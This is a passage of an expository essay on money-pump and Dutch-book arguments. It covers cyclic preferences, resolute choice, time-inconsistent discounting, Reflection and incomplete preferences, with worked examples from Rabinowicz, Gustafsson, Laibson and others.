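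In the last version, the waiter rolls a die. If it shows a six, the customer may change his order for $1, and the waiter rolls again. On any other number, the order goes to the kitchen. Assuming the waiter rolls again whether or not the customer changes his order, accepting always leaves the customer one step further round the cycle than refusing would, however many sixes follow. If he prefers this in every case, he accepts each time, and has a 1 in 216 chance of rolling through three sixes in a row and ending up back at his first pizza with $3 less. He is therefore vulnerable to the loss, though it is too unlikely to make the restaurant much money.

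### Trusting one's later choices

Both Rabinowicz's pump with repeated offers and the pump with payment at the start seem to require the agent to trust that it will choose rationally later, whatever it has done before. Critics of backward induction object that the agent may lose this trust after a mistake, since an agent that has just acted irrationally has some reason to expect that it will do so again.

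Gustafsson shows how this doubt could stop the pump with repeated offers. Suppose the agent expects to end up with B if it refuses the first offer, but to choose badly afterwards and end up with C if it accepts. It prefers B to C, so it refuses. Accepting would therefore be irrational, so the bad choices it predicts would come only after an irrational one. To rule out such predictions, we would have to require that a rational agent keep trusting itself after a mistake.

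Rabinowicz replied that, in a short series of trades, a confident agent could dismiss one or two mistakes as isolated. In *A Deluxe Money Pump* (2014), Dougherty answered that one mistake might be enough to shake a less confident agent.

The pump with payment at the start avoids this problem because backward induction recommends accepting at every choice, and accepting ends the trading. We need to assume only that the agent stays rational, and trusts itself to stay rational, at choices it can reach without making a mistake.

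Gustafsson and Rabinowicz show this by supposing that it is rational to refuse A−. The agent then reaches the second choice still trusting itself to choose rationally. If refusing B were also rational, the agent would expect to take C at the third choice. But it prefers B to C, so refusing B would be irrational. At the first choice, the agent must therefore expect to take B at the second. Since it prefers A− to B, refusing A− is irrational, which contradicts the assumption.

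Dougherty tries to do without backward induction. In his example, Jones has a pint each of vanilla, chocolate and strawberry ice cream. She prefers vanilla to chocolate, chocolate to strawberry, and strawberry to vanilla. An ice-cream seller offers to swap her vanilla for strawberry for a small charge, then a strawberry for a chocolate, then a chocolate for a vanilla. She prefers to accept each swap whatever she does about the other two. If she accepts them all, she still has one pint of each flavour but less money.

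Jones can foresee this, but that doesn't give her a reason to refuse the first swap. If she refused only that one, she would keep her money and end up with two pints of vanilla, one of chocolate and no strawberry. She would rather pay to have a pint of strawberry in place of the second vanilla.

The argument works only if her preference between one more pint of one flavour and one more of another doesn't depend on how much ice cream she already has. Dougherty admits that it fails against someone whose preferences are cyclic for single pints but not for larger amounts, and that it doesn't apply to goods that don't come in units. The argument also requires that her choices don't affect each other. If accepting the first swap would cause her to accept the rest, and refusing it would cause her to refuse them, she should refuse. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz doubt that we can exclude such effects,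 since a choice now might make her less rational later. Their own money pump needs a stronger assumption about planning but applies to more kinds of goods.

### Keeping to a plan

An agent could also avoid the loss by choosing a plan at the start and sticking to it. Edward McClennen defended this policy, known as resolute choice, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). In the pump with payment at the start, a resolute agent plans to refuse all three offers. When it reaches the third choice, it turns down C, keeps A, and pays nothing.

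The agent first has to choose a plan, which is difficult if, for every outcome it could aim for, there is another it prefers. Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if the agent can still make a rational choice from the whole set of options, and vicious if it can't. Resolute choice helps only with benign cycles. McClennen assumes that some option is always worthy of choice, so in his theory every cycle is benign.

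It is also unclear how the agent manages to turn down C at the third choice. Gustafsson considers several explanations and rejects each as a reply to the money pump.

The simplest objection is that the agent acts against its preference. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because the agent's preferences already reflect everything it cares about. A defender can reply that the plan serves the agent well, since without it the agent would have ended up with A−. Gustafsson answers that this was a reason for adopting the plan at the first choice. By the third choice, A− is no longer available, and the agent is choosing between A and something it prefers to A.

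This answer is convincing if we judge each choice separately. But an agent that follows Gustafsson's advice at every choice pays for A, while one that acts against its preference at the third choice keeps A for free. McClennen's supporters think we should judge a way of choosing by its results over the whole series.

According to Rabinowicz, McClennen's own explanation is that adopting a plan changes the agent's preferences. Once the agent decides to keep A, it comes to prefer A to C. Gustafsson replies that the agent then escapes the money pump by giving up its cyclic preferences, which concedes the argument.

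He adds that the decision problem should include changing one's preferences as a separate option, which could have a disadvantage large enough to make it unattractive. In 2000, Rabinowicz disagreed with treating plan-keeping as an extra option. He wrote that a resolute agent isn't a robot and has to carry out its plan one decision at a time, with a chance to depart from it at each one.

If a plan instead made the agent unable to accept C, there would be no such chances. Gustafsson objects that people who adopt plans can still break them. An agent that could make itself unable to break a plan would face a different decision problem from the one in the money pump.

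Finally, the agent might care about keeping to its plans. It could then prefer "A, having kept to my plan" to "C, having broken it", even though it prefers C to A when no plan is involved. Gustafsson argues that it is unreasonable to care about this for its own sake, because having made a plan is no reason to carry it out. He says the same about a dislike of being money-pumped, because someone who holds B and could buy back A has already lost the chance to keep A for free and should treat that loss as a sunk cost.

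Like Broome's test, this argument depends on a judgement about what people may reasonably want, and Gustafsson acknowledges that it goes beyond a purely formal theory of rationality. Someone who takes pride in finishing what they start may reject the argument.

Gustafsson also considers a more cautious policy of following a plan unless one prefers to depart from it. This policy doesn't help here, because the agent prefers C to A, but it matters when an agent can't rank the options.

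Rabinowicz takes a middle position. He thinks the self-control to carry out plans is useful and that people can improve it by training, but he denies that rationality requires it. In his view, a person should choose among the plans she would actually carry out. If she knows that she would give in and take C, keeping A isn't one of her options, and she may be entirely rational in paying for A−.

He therefore doubts that money pumps prove cyclic preferences irrational, even though he showed that they work against agents with foresight. He gives the example of a married couple who share their property but decide separately. Suppose the wife prefers C to A and A to B, while the husband prefers B to C. A trader can get the wife to swap A for C, the husband to swap C for B, and the wife to pay to swap B for A. Neither has cyclic preferences, but together they lose money, even if both know exactly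 what is happening. Rabinowicz thinks a single person who makes decisions at different times may be in a similar position.

The comparison with the couple explains how a series of rational choices can produce a loss, but it is a weaker excuse for cyclic preferences. The couple's loss comes from a disagreement between two people. The agent in the money pump has all three preferences throughout, so it can't blame its loss on a disagreement with its later self.

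Rabinowicz also argues that we should judge preferences partly by the reasons for them. Suppose a shopper is choosing between three boxes of Christmas decorations, each containing a red, a blue and a green ball. Whenever she compares two boxes, she can see a difference in only one colour. She prefers the red ball in A to the one in B, the blue ball in B to the one in C, and the green ball in C to the one in A. She has a sensible reason for each preference, but together the preferences form a cycle. The money pump shows that acting on these preferences may leave her worse off, but it doesn't show which of her reasons was bad.

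### Remembering the past and letting it count

To carry out a plan, an agent has to remember it. The chapter *McClennen on Resolute Choice* argues that McClennen's idea of commitment presupposes more basic ideas of evaluation and memory. Memory can stop some money pumps even without foresight. An agent in the standard pump could refuse the last swap because it remembers having A and doesn't want to pay to get it back. It would end up with B, which isn't a worse version of anything it gave up.

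In the pump with payment at the start, however, the agent pays before it has anything to remember. Memory can help only if the agent expects it to affect the third choice, for example because the agent will remember its plan to refuse C.

The agent could instead adopt a rule against ending up with a worse version of something it could have had. It would then refuse A− at the first choice and take B at the second. This avoids the loss, but the agent prefers A− to B, so by its own standards it has done worse than if it had paid the fee.

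Gustafsson discusses a rule of this kind called self-regulation. Under this rule, an agent avoids, where possible, any option that might lead to an outcome it would never have chosen from the full list. He objects that the argument for accepting A− still applies, and he constructs another pump in which the rule does not protect the agent.

Suppose the agent has $10 and a ticket that gives it an equal chance of A, B or C. After the draw, a trader will offer, for $2, to swap the agent's prize for the one it prefers, and the agent would accept. The agent will then pay $2 whichever prize it draws, and its chance of ending up with each prize will still be one in three. Before the draw, the trader offers to cancel the later swap for $1.

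If the agent pays, it has the same chances and $9, whereas it expects to have those chances and only $8 if it doesn't pay. It would never have chosen either outcome from the full list, because refusing both offers would have left it with the same chances and $10. The rule therefore doesn't distinguish between them, and the agent pays the $1.

Gustafsson's arguments against agents with foresight assume a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability, which holds that whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on parts of the decision problem that the agent can no longer reach. The agent may still remember anything about its past. If it cares about what it has turned down, the description of the outcomes should include that, but the past can't affect whether a choice is rational in any other way.

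Suppose two agents have the same cyclic preferences, and each is choosing between A and C. One has A, and a stranger has just offered it C. The other has already refused A− and B because it planned to keep A. If separability is true, both should take C, but a resolute agent in the second position would keep A.

Someone who rejects separability has to explain why two agents with the same preferences over the same two outcomes should choose differently. The explanation has to be that a rational agent may choose A while preferring C. It can't be that the second agent cares about its plan, because that would change the outcomes and leave separability intact. Someone who accepts separability has to say that an agent can be rational at every choice and still pay for something it could have kept.

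Rejecting separability protects cyclic preferences, but it also removes familiar arguments for other axioms. In McClennen's framework, the requirements that preferences form an ordering and satisfy independence both follow from several plausible conditions on choices over time, including separability. He argues that these conditions can conflict, and that if we weaken them to avoid the conflict, the usual foundations of rational choice no longer hold. Defenders of the axioms could still support them in other ways.

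### Which of these agents are coherent

Coherence in the representable sense depends only on an agent's preferences, but whether an agent with cyclic preferences is coherent in the loss-free sense also depends on how it chooses. The table is for an agent that knows all the offers in advance.

| How the agent chooses | Result when payment comes at the start | Loss-free | Representable |
|---|---|---|---|
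| By backward induction | It pays for A− | No | No |
| By self-regulation | It ends up with B | No, because it pays in the lottery pump | No |
| By keeping to a plan against its preferences | It keeps A | Yes, if it always keeps to a plan that isn't dominated | No |
| By changing its preferences to fit its plan | It keeps A | Yes, while the new preferences last | Yes, if they satisfy all the axioms |
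| By caring about whether it keeps to its plan | It keeps A | Yes, if it cares enough | Possibly, if the outcomes include plan-keeping |

The agent avoids dominated strategies by acting against its preferences, but those preferences are still cyclic. It is therefore coherent in the loss-free sense but not in the representable sense. If resolute choice is rational, an agent doesn't need a utility function to avoid losses. Because this agent loses no money, Gustafsson can resist that conclusion only by arguing that its way of choosing is irrational.

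This agent also needs to know which offers are coming. If a trader surprises it with one swap after another, it has no plan to keep to, and it may end up back at A with less money unless it has a suitable rule about past choices. An agent that values having item x and an amount of money m at u(x) + m can avoid this loss without foreseeing offers or remembering past choices.

Whether an agent that uses backward induction leaks value depends on which plans we count as available. Gustafsson counts any plan the agent could intentionally follow, so refusing all three offers is available and paying for A− is a leak. If we count only the plans the agent would carry out, as Rabinowicz recommends when a person is deciding what to do, then keeping A was never available and the agent didn't leak. But this would excuse the agent because of its preference for C over A, which the argument calls into question.

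## Agents whose preferences change over time

A flip-flopping agent may disagree with its later self, unlike the agent in the money pump. The agent can pay to swap red for green, and later pay to swap back, without having cyclic preferences at any moment. Whether it has made a mistake depends on what it ranks differently at the two times.

### Paying to switch every week

Suppose a man owns one shirt and likes to wear green at weekends and red on weekdays. A shop near his home will swap a green shirt for a red one, or a red for a green, for $1. He pays every Saturday and every Monday, so in a year he goes from red to green and back 52 times and spends $104. He wastes none of this money, because no cheaper plan would put him in the right shirt each day.

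If the shop also sold a second shirt for $20, he could buy it, wear the same colours on the same days, and end the year with $84 more. The weekly fees would then be an avoidable loss, although his preferences would be the same as they were without this option.

The fees also have to be worth paying. Switching to green on Saturday and back to red on Monday costs him $2 and gives him two days in green. If those two days are worth only $1.50 to him, he should stay in red all week. He might still pay on Saturday if he compared the $1.50 with that day's fee and forgot Monday's. This would be a poor plan by his own standards, but it wouldn't be a leak, because the fees buy him two days in green that a week in red doesn't include.

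Hunger changes preferences in a similar way. At noon a woman would pay $6 for a sandwich, and an hour later, after eating it, she wouldn't pay $2 for another. At breakfast, she would have predicted and approved of this change. Her preference depends on whether she has eaten, so a full description of the outcome has to include that as well as the time.

But suppose hunger also distorts her view of what she will want later. At noon she buys three sandwiches for $18, intending to eat two of them in the afternoon. After eating one, she doesn't want the others and sells them back for $1 each, so she has paid $16 for a lunch she could have had for $6. The value she placed on an afternoon sandwich after lunch fell from $6 at noon to less than $1 at one o'clock.

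### The dated-outcome criterion

An agent can rank "red today" and "green today" differently on different days and still have coherent preferences, provided that it always ranks the same dated outcomes the same way. The man with the shirts meets this condition. On Saturday he already prefers red for Monday, and on Monday he still thinks green was right for Saturday. One utility function can represent all his choices by taking the money he has left and adding a fixed bonus for each day in the right colour. An agent that plans by such a function never chooses a dominated strategy, because a better version of the same outcome would score higher.

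Economists call this condition time consistency and distinguish it from stationarity and time invariance. Preferences are stationary if, on any given day, delaying two dated rewards equally never changes which one the agent prefers. They are time invariant if the ranking stays the same when the two rewards and the day of asking all move by the same amount. The man's preferences aren't stationary, because on Saturday he prefers green for that day but red for Monday. They aren't time invariant either, because on Monday he prefers red for that day.

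There is nothing wrong with violating stationarity. In an example from Schwarz, a host wants wine on day 10 because her friends are coming to dinner that evening, and she doesn't want it on any other evening. Her preferences violate stationarity, but she doesn't disagree with her future self, who will also want wine on day 10.

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, point out that stationarity and time invariance together imply time consistency, but the converse is false. Suppose that on day 0 an agent prefers X on day 10 to Y on day 11. By time invariance, on day 5 it prefers X on day 15 to Y on day 16. By stationarity, its preference stays the same when both rewards are moved five days earlier, so on day 5 it still prefers X on day 10 to Y on day 11. Millner and Heal apply the distinction to groups. If no single member dictates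 a group's preferences, those preferences can't be stationary, but they may be time consistent if the group gives up time invariance.

The criterion also limits how an agent can discount the future, which means giving less weight to later rewards. Let D(s, t) be the weight that the agent gives on day s to a dollar on day t, with D(s, s) = 1. To be time consistent, it must give any two days the same relative weight whenever it compares them. Write G(t) for D(0, t), the weight as seen from day 0. Comparing day t with day s itself then gives

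D(s, t) / D(s, s) = G(t) / G(s), so D(s, t) = G(t) / G(s).

G can be any positive function. For example, a woman who will move abroad in June can give little weight to what happens in her present city after she leaves, as long as she uses the same function throughout.

But suppose the weight depends only on the delay, so that D(s, t) = d(t − s). The equation then becomes d(m + n) = d(m) × d(n), and therefore d(n) = d(1)ⁿ. This is exponential discounting, which takes the same percentage off for each extra day, and it is the only time-consistent way to discount by delay alone.

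### A discounter that reverses its choice

People in experiments tend to be more impatient about delays that start soon than about equal delays that start later. A hyperbolic discount function describes this pattern. Suppose an agent values a sum of money at

amount / (1 + 0.2 × days until it arrives).

The agent has a claim to $100 on day 30. A trader offers to swap it for a claim to $110 on day 31, and later offers to reverse the swap.

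| Day | Value of $100 on day 30 | Value of $110 on day 31 | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 / 7 = 14.29 | 110 / 7.2 = 15.28 | It pays $0.50 to swap the $100 for the $110 |
| 25 | 100 / 2 = 50 | 110 / 2.2 = 50 | It is indifferent |
| 30 | 100 | 110 / 1.2 = 91.67 | It pays $5 to swap the $110 for the $100 |

The agent receives $100 on day 30, as it would have without trading, but it has paid $5.50 in fees. The trader could have charged almost $0.99 for the first swap and $8.33 for the second. Ainslie, whose work made hyperbolic discounting well known, describes the same danger in *Hyperbolic discounting versus conditioning and framing*, where he notes that a competitor can exploit someone with such preferences by repeatedly buying from her when her valuation is low.

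On any one day, the agent ranks every claim by a number, so it never has a preference cycle. It pays for swaps in both directions because its preferences on day 0 and day 30 disagree. Impatience alone would not cause this. An agent that takes 10 per cent off for each day of delay values $110 tomorrow at $99, so it prefers the $100 on every day up to day 30. An agent that takes off 1 per cent values $110 tomorrow at $108.90, so it always prefers the $110.

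Experimenters looking for such reversals often ask people about both pairs of rewards on the same day. Someone who prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, violates stationarity. She may still be time consistent, since she may have a special reason to want money today and already know that in a month she will be willing to wait. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, designed experiments that separate the three properties. At least half of his subjects were time consistent, but only three quarters of those made stationary choices. About half of the time-inconsistent subjects had stationary preferences, so extra impatience about immediate rewards can't explain their changes of mind. Halevy concludes that his results challenge the view that this bias is the main source of inconsistency.

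An inconsistent discounter can also lose value without returning to where it started. Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, imagines a woman with claims to 3, 2 and 1 units of consumption on three successive days. Her satisfaction from a day's consumption c is ln c, the natural logarithm, so extra units matter less the more she has. On any day, she gives each later day half the weight of the present one. On day 1 she therefore maximises

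ln c₁ + ½ ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃.

On day 1, the agent gives days 2 and 3 equal weight and wrongly assumes that she will still do so on day 2. On day 2, she gives day 3 only half the weight of day 2. A trader makes her one offer on each of the first two days, and each is just good enough for her to accept.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her original claims | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| After the trade on day 1 | 2.91 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
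| After the trade on day 2 | 2.91 | 1.84 | 0.92 |

She ends up with less on all three days than if she had refused to trade. On day 1 she gave up consumption to even out days 2 and 3, and on day 2 she gave up more to make them uneven again.

### What foresight changes, and what it costs

If the agent with the $100 claim knows how it will choose on day 30, it can use backward induction. It sees that it would later pay $5 to undo the first swap and end up with its original $100 claim, having paid two fees. So it refuses the first swap and loses nothing. Laibson likewise shows that a woman who predicted her own choices would keep her 3, 2 and 1 units.

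However, foresight doesn't get the agent the $110 it wants on day 0, so it may be willing to pay to bind itself. Suppose the trader will make the first swap for free and, for $0.60, will also lock the new claim so that nobody can reverse the swap. On day 0, the locked claim is worth 15.28 − 0.60 = 14.68 to the agent, compared with 14.29 for the $100, so the agent buys the lock.

A time-consistent agent would never pay for this lock. It could make the free swap, refuse to reverse it on day 30, and end up with the same $110 while keeping the $0.60. Whether the inconsistent agent has lost value depends, as it did for the agent that paid for A−, on whether we count plans that it could follow but wouldn't. If we don't count them, it hasn't lost value, because the $0.60 bought something it couldn't have had otherwise.

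Binding has drawbacks besides the fee. Laibson notes that irreversible contracts are risky if the person might have made a mistake, and that a good contract would have to be complicated enough to allow for unexpected events. A third party could undo the arrangement by offering a way out. Only someone who foresees her change of mind will buy a contract.

Competition between traders can protect people who lack foresight. It would get Laibson's woman better prices, so she would move from 3, 2 and 1 units to 3, 1.5 and 1.5, and then back to 3, 2 and 1, going round in a circle but losing nothing. Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove a general result of this kind for people whose preferences are time separable, meaning that they value a stream of consumption by adding up separate values for each day. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* offers an alternative condition,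 effective consistency, under which a consumer with changing tastes can't be led to impoverish herself in a market.

These results depend on trading being nearly free. In an earlier version of *Safety in Markets*, Yariv and Laibson (2004) add transaction costs, such as the fee for each shirt. They find that Dutch books become plausible, but only for people who are wrong about their own future behaviour.

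Even a competitive market and perfect foresight don't guarantee a good result. Suppose the woman starts with claims to 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units on days 1, 2 and 3, and can trade a unit on one day for a unit on any other. She knows that on day 2 she will move some consumption forward from day 3 whatever she does now, so she takes more on day 1 and ends up with 3, 2 and 1 units. She still has six units in total, so she hasn't simply ended up with less, but on all three days she would rather have the original claims. On day 1 she dislikes how little is left for day 3, on day 2 she has less to look forward to, and on day 3 she has less to consume.

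If the agent cares only about the amounts she gets each day, her choices aren't dominated. But if we treat her as three people, one for each day, all three prefer another outcome to the one she gets.

### Unforeseen changes of taste

A man pays $200 for a tattoo when he is 20. At 40 he no longer likes it and pays $1,000 to have it removed. He has gone in a circle, ending up without a tattoo again but $1,200 poorer. He has also violated the dated-outcome criterion, because at 20 he wanted to have the tattoo at 60, and at 40 he no longer wants to have it at 60.

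But he enjoyed the tattoo for most of the twenty years, and the fees paid for having it during that time. Unless he could have had the same twenty years for less money, he hasn't lost value needlessly. An agent that violates the criterion is vulnerable to needless losses but won't necessarily suffer one.

The result is different when the agent gets nothing between the two payments. Suppose a tenant has booked flat A for next year. In spring she pays $50 to change her booking to flat B, and in autumn, when her tastes have changed, she pays $50 to change it back. She never lives in B, so she ends up with the flat she had already booked and $100 less. She loses value for the same reason as an agent who trades in a circle among tickets that all concern one fixed date.

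It would be harsh to call her irrational, though, because in spring she had no reason to expect the change. Gustafsson excuses an agent that doesn't know what decisions it faces, and an agent that can't know what it will want seems to deserve a similar excuse. She loses this excuse if she changes her mind every autumn. She should then wait until December to choose, provided the fee will be the same. Even an agent that redraws its ranking at random each morning can predict that the ranking will change, so it has a reason not to pay now for something it will use much later.

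Another defence is that the person who pays in spring and the person who pays in autumn aren't, in the relevant sense, the same agent. Rabinowicz's comparison with a married couple who decide separately was a weak defence of cyclic preferences, but it is a much better defence of changing tastes. He thinks a rational agent must coordinate the decisions it makes at one moment, but has much less need to coordinate decisions it makes at different times.

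Treating the selves separately doesn't remove every loss. The agent that paid $5.50 to keep its $100 got the swap it wanted on day 0 and the opposite swap on day 30, but at both times it would prefer the outcome with no trades and no fees. Two people in this position would both be worse off because they failed to cooperate.

The man with the tattoo is in a different position. At 20 he prefers having a tattoo for twenty years to never having one, and at 40 he prefers a bare arm to a tattoo for life. Never getting the tattoo would have been worse by his younger self's standards, and keeping it would have been worse by his older self's, so neither alternative is better than what he did by the standards of both. Calling his $1,200 a loss would mean taking the older self's side against the younger one.

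### Changes of mind that come from learning

An agent can reasonably change how it ranks dated outcomes. For example, a woman has a ticket for an outdoor concert on Saturday. On Monday the forecast predicts rain, and she pays $10 to exchange the ticket for a theatre seat. On Thursday the forecast changes to sunshine, and she pays another $10 to change back, which leaves her with her original ticket and $20 less.

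She would have done better to refuse both exchanges, but if the first forecast had been right, refusing would have left her in the rain. A fair assessment compares her plan with the alternatives across all the ways the week could have gone, and the alternatives may not dominate hers. The criterion therefore applies to an agent that has learned nothing relevant between exchanges. To assess an agent that has, we need to know how its beliefs should change.

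The standard rule for updating on new evidence is conditionalization, and an agent that plans to update by another rule loses 10 cents to the barometer book. Skyrms's converse theorem shows that an agent that conditionalizes avoids such books. The barometer book works only against an agent that is committed to its plan. But The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an agent that may depart from its plan is sometimes still vulnerable, because the bookmaker can add a side bet that pays him if the agent does depart.

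Dmitri Gallow pointed out in 2019 that conditionalization protects an agent from certain loss only if the pieces of evidence it might receive are mutually exclusive.

Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in box 1, 2 or 3. In the evening, a host will truthfully tell a contestant either that it isn't in box 1 or that it isn't in box 3. If she conditionalizes on whichever fact she learns, her credence in box 2 will rise from 1/3 to 1/2. In the morning, she sells a bookmaker a $2 ticket that pays $6 if the prize is in box 2. In the evening, she buys it back for $3. She loses $1 wherever the prize is.

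She can avoid this by conditionalizing on the host's statement itself, instead of only on the fact it conveyed. He makes only one of the two statements, so the two possible pieces of evidence are mutually exclusive. If he would be equally likely to make either statement when the prize is in box 2, her credence stays at 1/3. But this repair requires her to always know exactly what evidence she might have received, and people often don't know that.

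### The Reflection principle

The contestant could have predicted in the morning that her credence in box 2 would be 1/2 by the evening. This suggests a direct test for changing beliefs. In 1984, van Fraassen proposed that an agent's present credence in A, given that its credence at some later time t will be r, should itself be r:

P(A given that P_t(A) = r) = r.

It follows that an agent's current credence should equal the average of its possible future credences, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. This principle, called Reflection, resembles the dated-outcome criterion. An agent may expect evidence to change its mind, but if it foresees a change in a particular direction, it should make that change now.

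Van Fraassen showed that a bookmaker can exploit an agent that violates Reflection. Rabinowicz works through an example adapted from Christensen. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 1 in 5 chance that, by the evening, a persuasive colleague will lower her credence in her team winning to 1/2. She now thinks that, if this happens, the team will still have a 3/4 chance of winning. The bookmaker offers her three bets, each fair by her credences at the time.

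| Bet | If the colleague fails | If the colleague succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Now, she pays $1 for a ticket that pays $5 if the colleague succeeds | She loses $1 | She gains $4 |
| Now, she pays $15 for a ticket that pays $20 if her team wins, with a refund if the colleague fails | She gets her $15 back | She has paid $15 for the ticket |
| In the evening, only if the colleague succeeds, she sells a ticket that pays $20 if her team wins | No bet | She receives $10 |
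| Total | −$1 | −$1 |

If the colleague succeeds, the payoffs of the two tickets cancel out whether or not the team wins, and she loses $5 on the tickets and gains $4 on the other bet.

She could foresee this and refuse the first two bets. But suppose the bookmaker is persistent, like the trader in Rabinowicz's money pump, and will offer the evening bet whatever she does now. Suppose he also pays her 10 cents for each bet she accepts. She knows that she will take the evening bet if her credence falls, and that refusing the first two won't prevent this. By backward induction, she should accept them and collect the 20 cents, although she can see that she will lose at least 70 cents overall.

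The first two bets only turn an expected loss into a certain one. If she refuses them, she still has a 1 in 5 chance of taking an evening bet on which, by her present credences, she expects to lose $5. Ignoring the small payments, that is already an expected loss of $1.

Rabinowicz compares a person who distrusts her future judgement with a wife who thinks her husband is too sceptical about something. A bookmaker can sell the first two bets to the wife and then, if necessary, make the third with the husband. The couple lose money, though it may be perfectly reasonable for the wife to distrust her husband's judgement. Rabinowicz argues that it may also be reasonable for a person to distrust her own future judgement.

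There are two well-known counterexamples to Reflection. William Talbott imagines a woman who is almost certain that she ate spaghetti last night. She eats it about one night in ten, so in a year, when she has forgotten the evening, her credence that she ate it will be about 0.1. Reflection would require her to have that credence now. Christensen imagines a man who has just taken a drug that will make him believe, an hour later, that he can fly. Reflection would require him to believe it now, but he shouldn't.

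Defenders of conditionalization need to explain why a Dutch book should count against breaking that rule but not against these two people. Rachael Briggs argues that the bets used against someone who breaks the laws of probability or conditionalization would lose her money in every possible world, while the bets used against someone who violates Reflection would not lose her money in some worlds where her credences are different. On this account, violating Reflection shows self-doubt rather than incoherence. Anna Mahtani replies that Briggs's test wrongly classes some cases of self-doubt as incoherent. She proposes a stricter test, and it is unclear whether the argument for conditionalization passes it.

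Richard Pettigrew suggests instead that the bets expose the person's failure to conditionalize, not her failure to obey Reflection, since someone who violates Reflection can't be planning to conditionalize. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that she is vulnerable whatever credences she comes to have, whether or not she follows an updating rule. Simon Huttegger accepts that violating Reflection departs from an ideal of consistency, but holds that it may be the most reasonable option in bad circumstances. His view fits both counterexamples. The man on the drug, for example, would only make things worse by adjusting his present beliefs to match his future ones.

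### Two ways to violate Reflection

In *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, Zollman and Dorst (2024) show that two agents can violate Reflection in the same way for very different reasons. Both agents have a credence of 0.5 that a coin will land heads. If it lands heads, they will become certain that it did, but if it lands tails, they will stay at 0.5. Their expected future credence in heads is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, while their present credence is 0.5.

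The unstable agent always knows her own credences, but she changes her view of what is possible. For example, a friend has promised to phone her if the coin lands heads. Today she is certain that he will keep his promise. When the phone doesn't ring, she starts to think that the coin may have landed heads and he forgot to call.

The non-introspective agent doesn't change her view of what is possible. She still knows that she would be certain if the coin had landed heads. If she knew that she was uncertain, she could work out that it landed tails, but she doesn't know that she is uncertain.

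Suppose an agent has to post a price at which she will buy or sell tickets that pay $1 if a coin lands heads. Her price is 50 cents today, and tomorrow it will be $1 if the coin has landed heads but still 50 cents if it has landed tails. A bookmaker can then make her lose 50 cents however the coin lands. Today he buys one ticket from her for 50 cents. If her price tomorrow is $1, he does nothing more, and she pays him $1 on the ticket. If her price is still 50 cents, he sells her two tickets for a total of $1, and both are worthless because the coin landed tails.

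The non-introspective agent can avoid the Dutch book by noticing the price she is about to post. If it is 50 cents, she can infer that she is uncertain, and therefore that the coin landed tails. But once she infers this, she no longer violates Reflection. Zollman and Dorst get different results when they restrict what the bookmaker can do.

| How the betting works | Unstable agent | Non-introspective agent |
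|---|---|---|
| She posts prices, and the bookmaker responds to them | She loses | She escapes only by learning her credences from her prices |
| The bookmaker makes offers, and adapts them to her answers | She loses | She escapes only by learning her credences from her answers |
| The bookmaker fixes all his offers in advance | She loses | She is safe, even while she violates Reflection |

The non-introspective agent is safe from fixed offers because her credences never get worse. Either they stay the same, or she becomes certain of the truth. She would therefore be at least as happy to leave any decision to her later self as to make it now. The unstable agent has no such reason to trust her later self, who takes seriously a possibility that the agent now rules out.

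Whether fixed offers are the fair test depends on how closely an agent's actions follow her credences. If she knows that she always acts on her credences, she can discover them by acting, so any violation of Reflection will be brief. If the connection is noisy, she may accept an even bet on rain while only 40 per cent confident of it. She then can't infer her credence from her choice, so her violation can last. But noise also makes a Dutch book harder to define, because even an agent whose credences break the laws of probability will sometimes refuse a bet, so no set of offers guarantees that she loses money. Zollman and Dorst leave open how to test such agents.

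They also point out that an agent can satisfy Reflection by refusing to learn. If the non-introspective agent ignored the news when the coin landed heads, her credence would stay at 0.5 in both cases and match her present one. She would then make worse decisions whenever it landed heads. If she can't learn what the absence of that news implies, Zollman and Dorst think it may be rational for her to keep the information and violate Reflection, even under a definition of coherence that counts her as exploitable.

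## Agents that switch between options they cannot rank

An agent can choose A over B today and B over A tomorrow without changing its preferences, because it may have no preference between them. Suppose a woman has offers of a job as an accountant (A) and a job as a musician (B). She knows what each would be like and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, an extra dollar of salary would make her prefer the job that offered it. But when the accountancy firm adds a dollar to its offer (A+), she still has no preference between that job and the musician's, although she prefers A+ to A. She also has no preference between the musician's job and the accountant's with a dollar less (A−). She has a preferential gap between the musician's job and all three versions of the accountant's.

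### Gaps and utility functions

Elliott Thornley, who uses these two careers as an example, warns that having to choose one doesn't mean she is indifferent between them. She might toss a coin, but people toss coins over hard choices as well as trivial ones.

A large enough improvement to one option will usually close a gap. *Of marbles and matchsticks* (Lederman 2023) describes Mira, who owns five marbles and five matchsticks and loves them for different reasons. She can't decide whether to give up two marbles for four matchsticks, and she still can't decide when offered five. But she would happily give up one matchstick for a hundred marbles. Similarly, a large enough salary might persuade the woman to become an accountant.

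No single utility function fits her preferences, because it would have to give A+ a higher number than A, yet give B the same number as both. John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that, for a finite set of options and preferences without cycles, this pattern is the only obstacle to a utility function. If, whenever an agent prefers one option to another, it also ranks every third option against at least one of them, we can sort its options into groups, put the groups in order, and treat options within a group as ties.

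### Two losses without a cycle

Suppose the woman has accepted A. A recruiter offers to swap it for B, and then B for A−. Her preferences permit both swaps. If she makes them, she ends up with her original job and a dollar less. Ruth Chang suggested a money pump of this kind in 1997, and Gustafsson discusses it in his defence of completeness. Thornley calls it the single-souring money pump, because one option comes back in a slightly worse form.

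The mirror case is the single-sweetening money pump. The recruiter again offers to swap A for B, and if she accepts, he will then offer to swap B for A+. She can refuse B without going against her preferences, but then she keeps A when accepting both swaps would have given her A+, the same job with a dollar more.

In both cases she loses value, because she ends up with a worse version of a job she could have had. Neither loss requires cyclic preferences, since her only strict preferences are A+ ≻ A ≻ A−. Her preferences don't force her into either loss. She loses by swapping in one case and by refusing to swap in the other, so neither always accepting swaps nor always refusing them would protect her from both.

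### Rules for choosing across a gap

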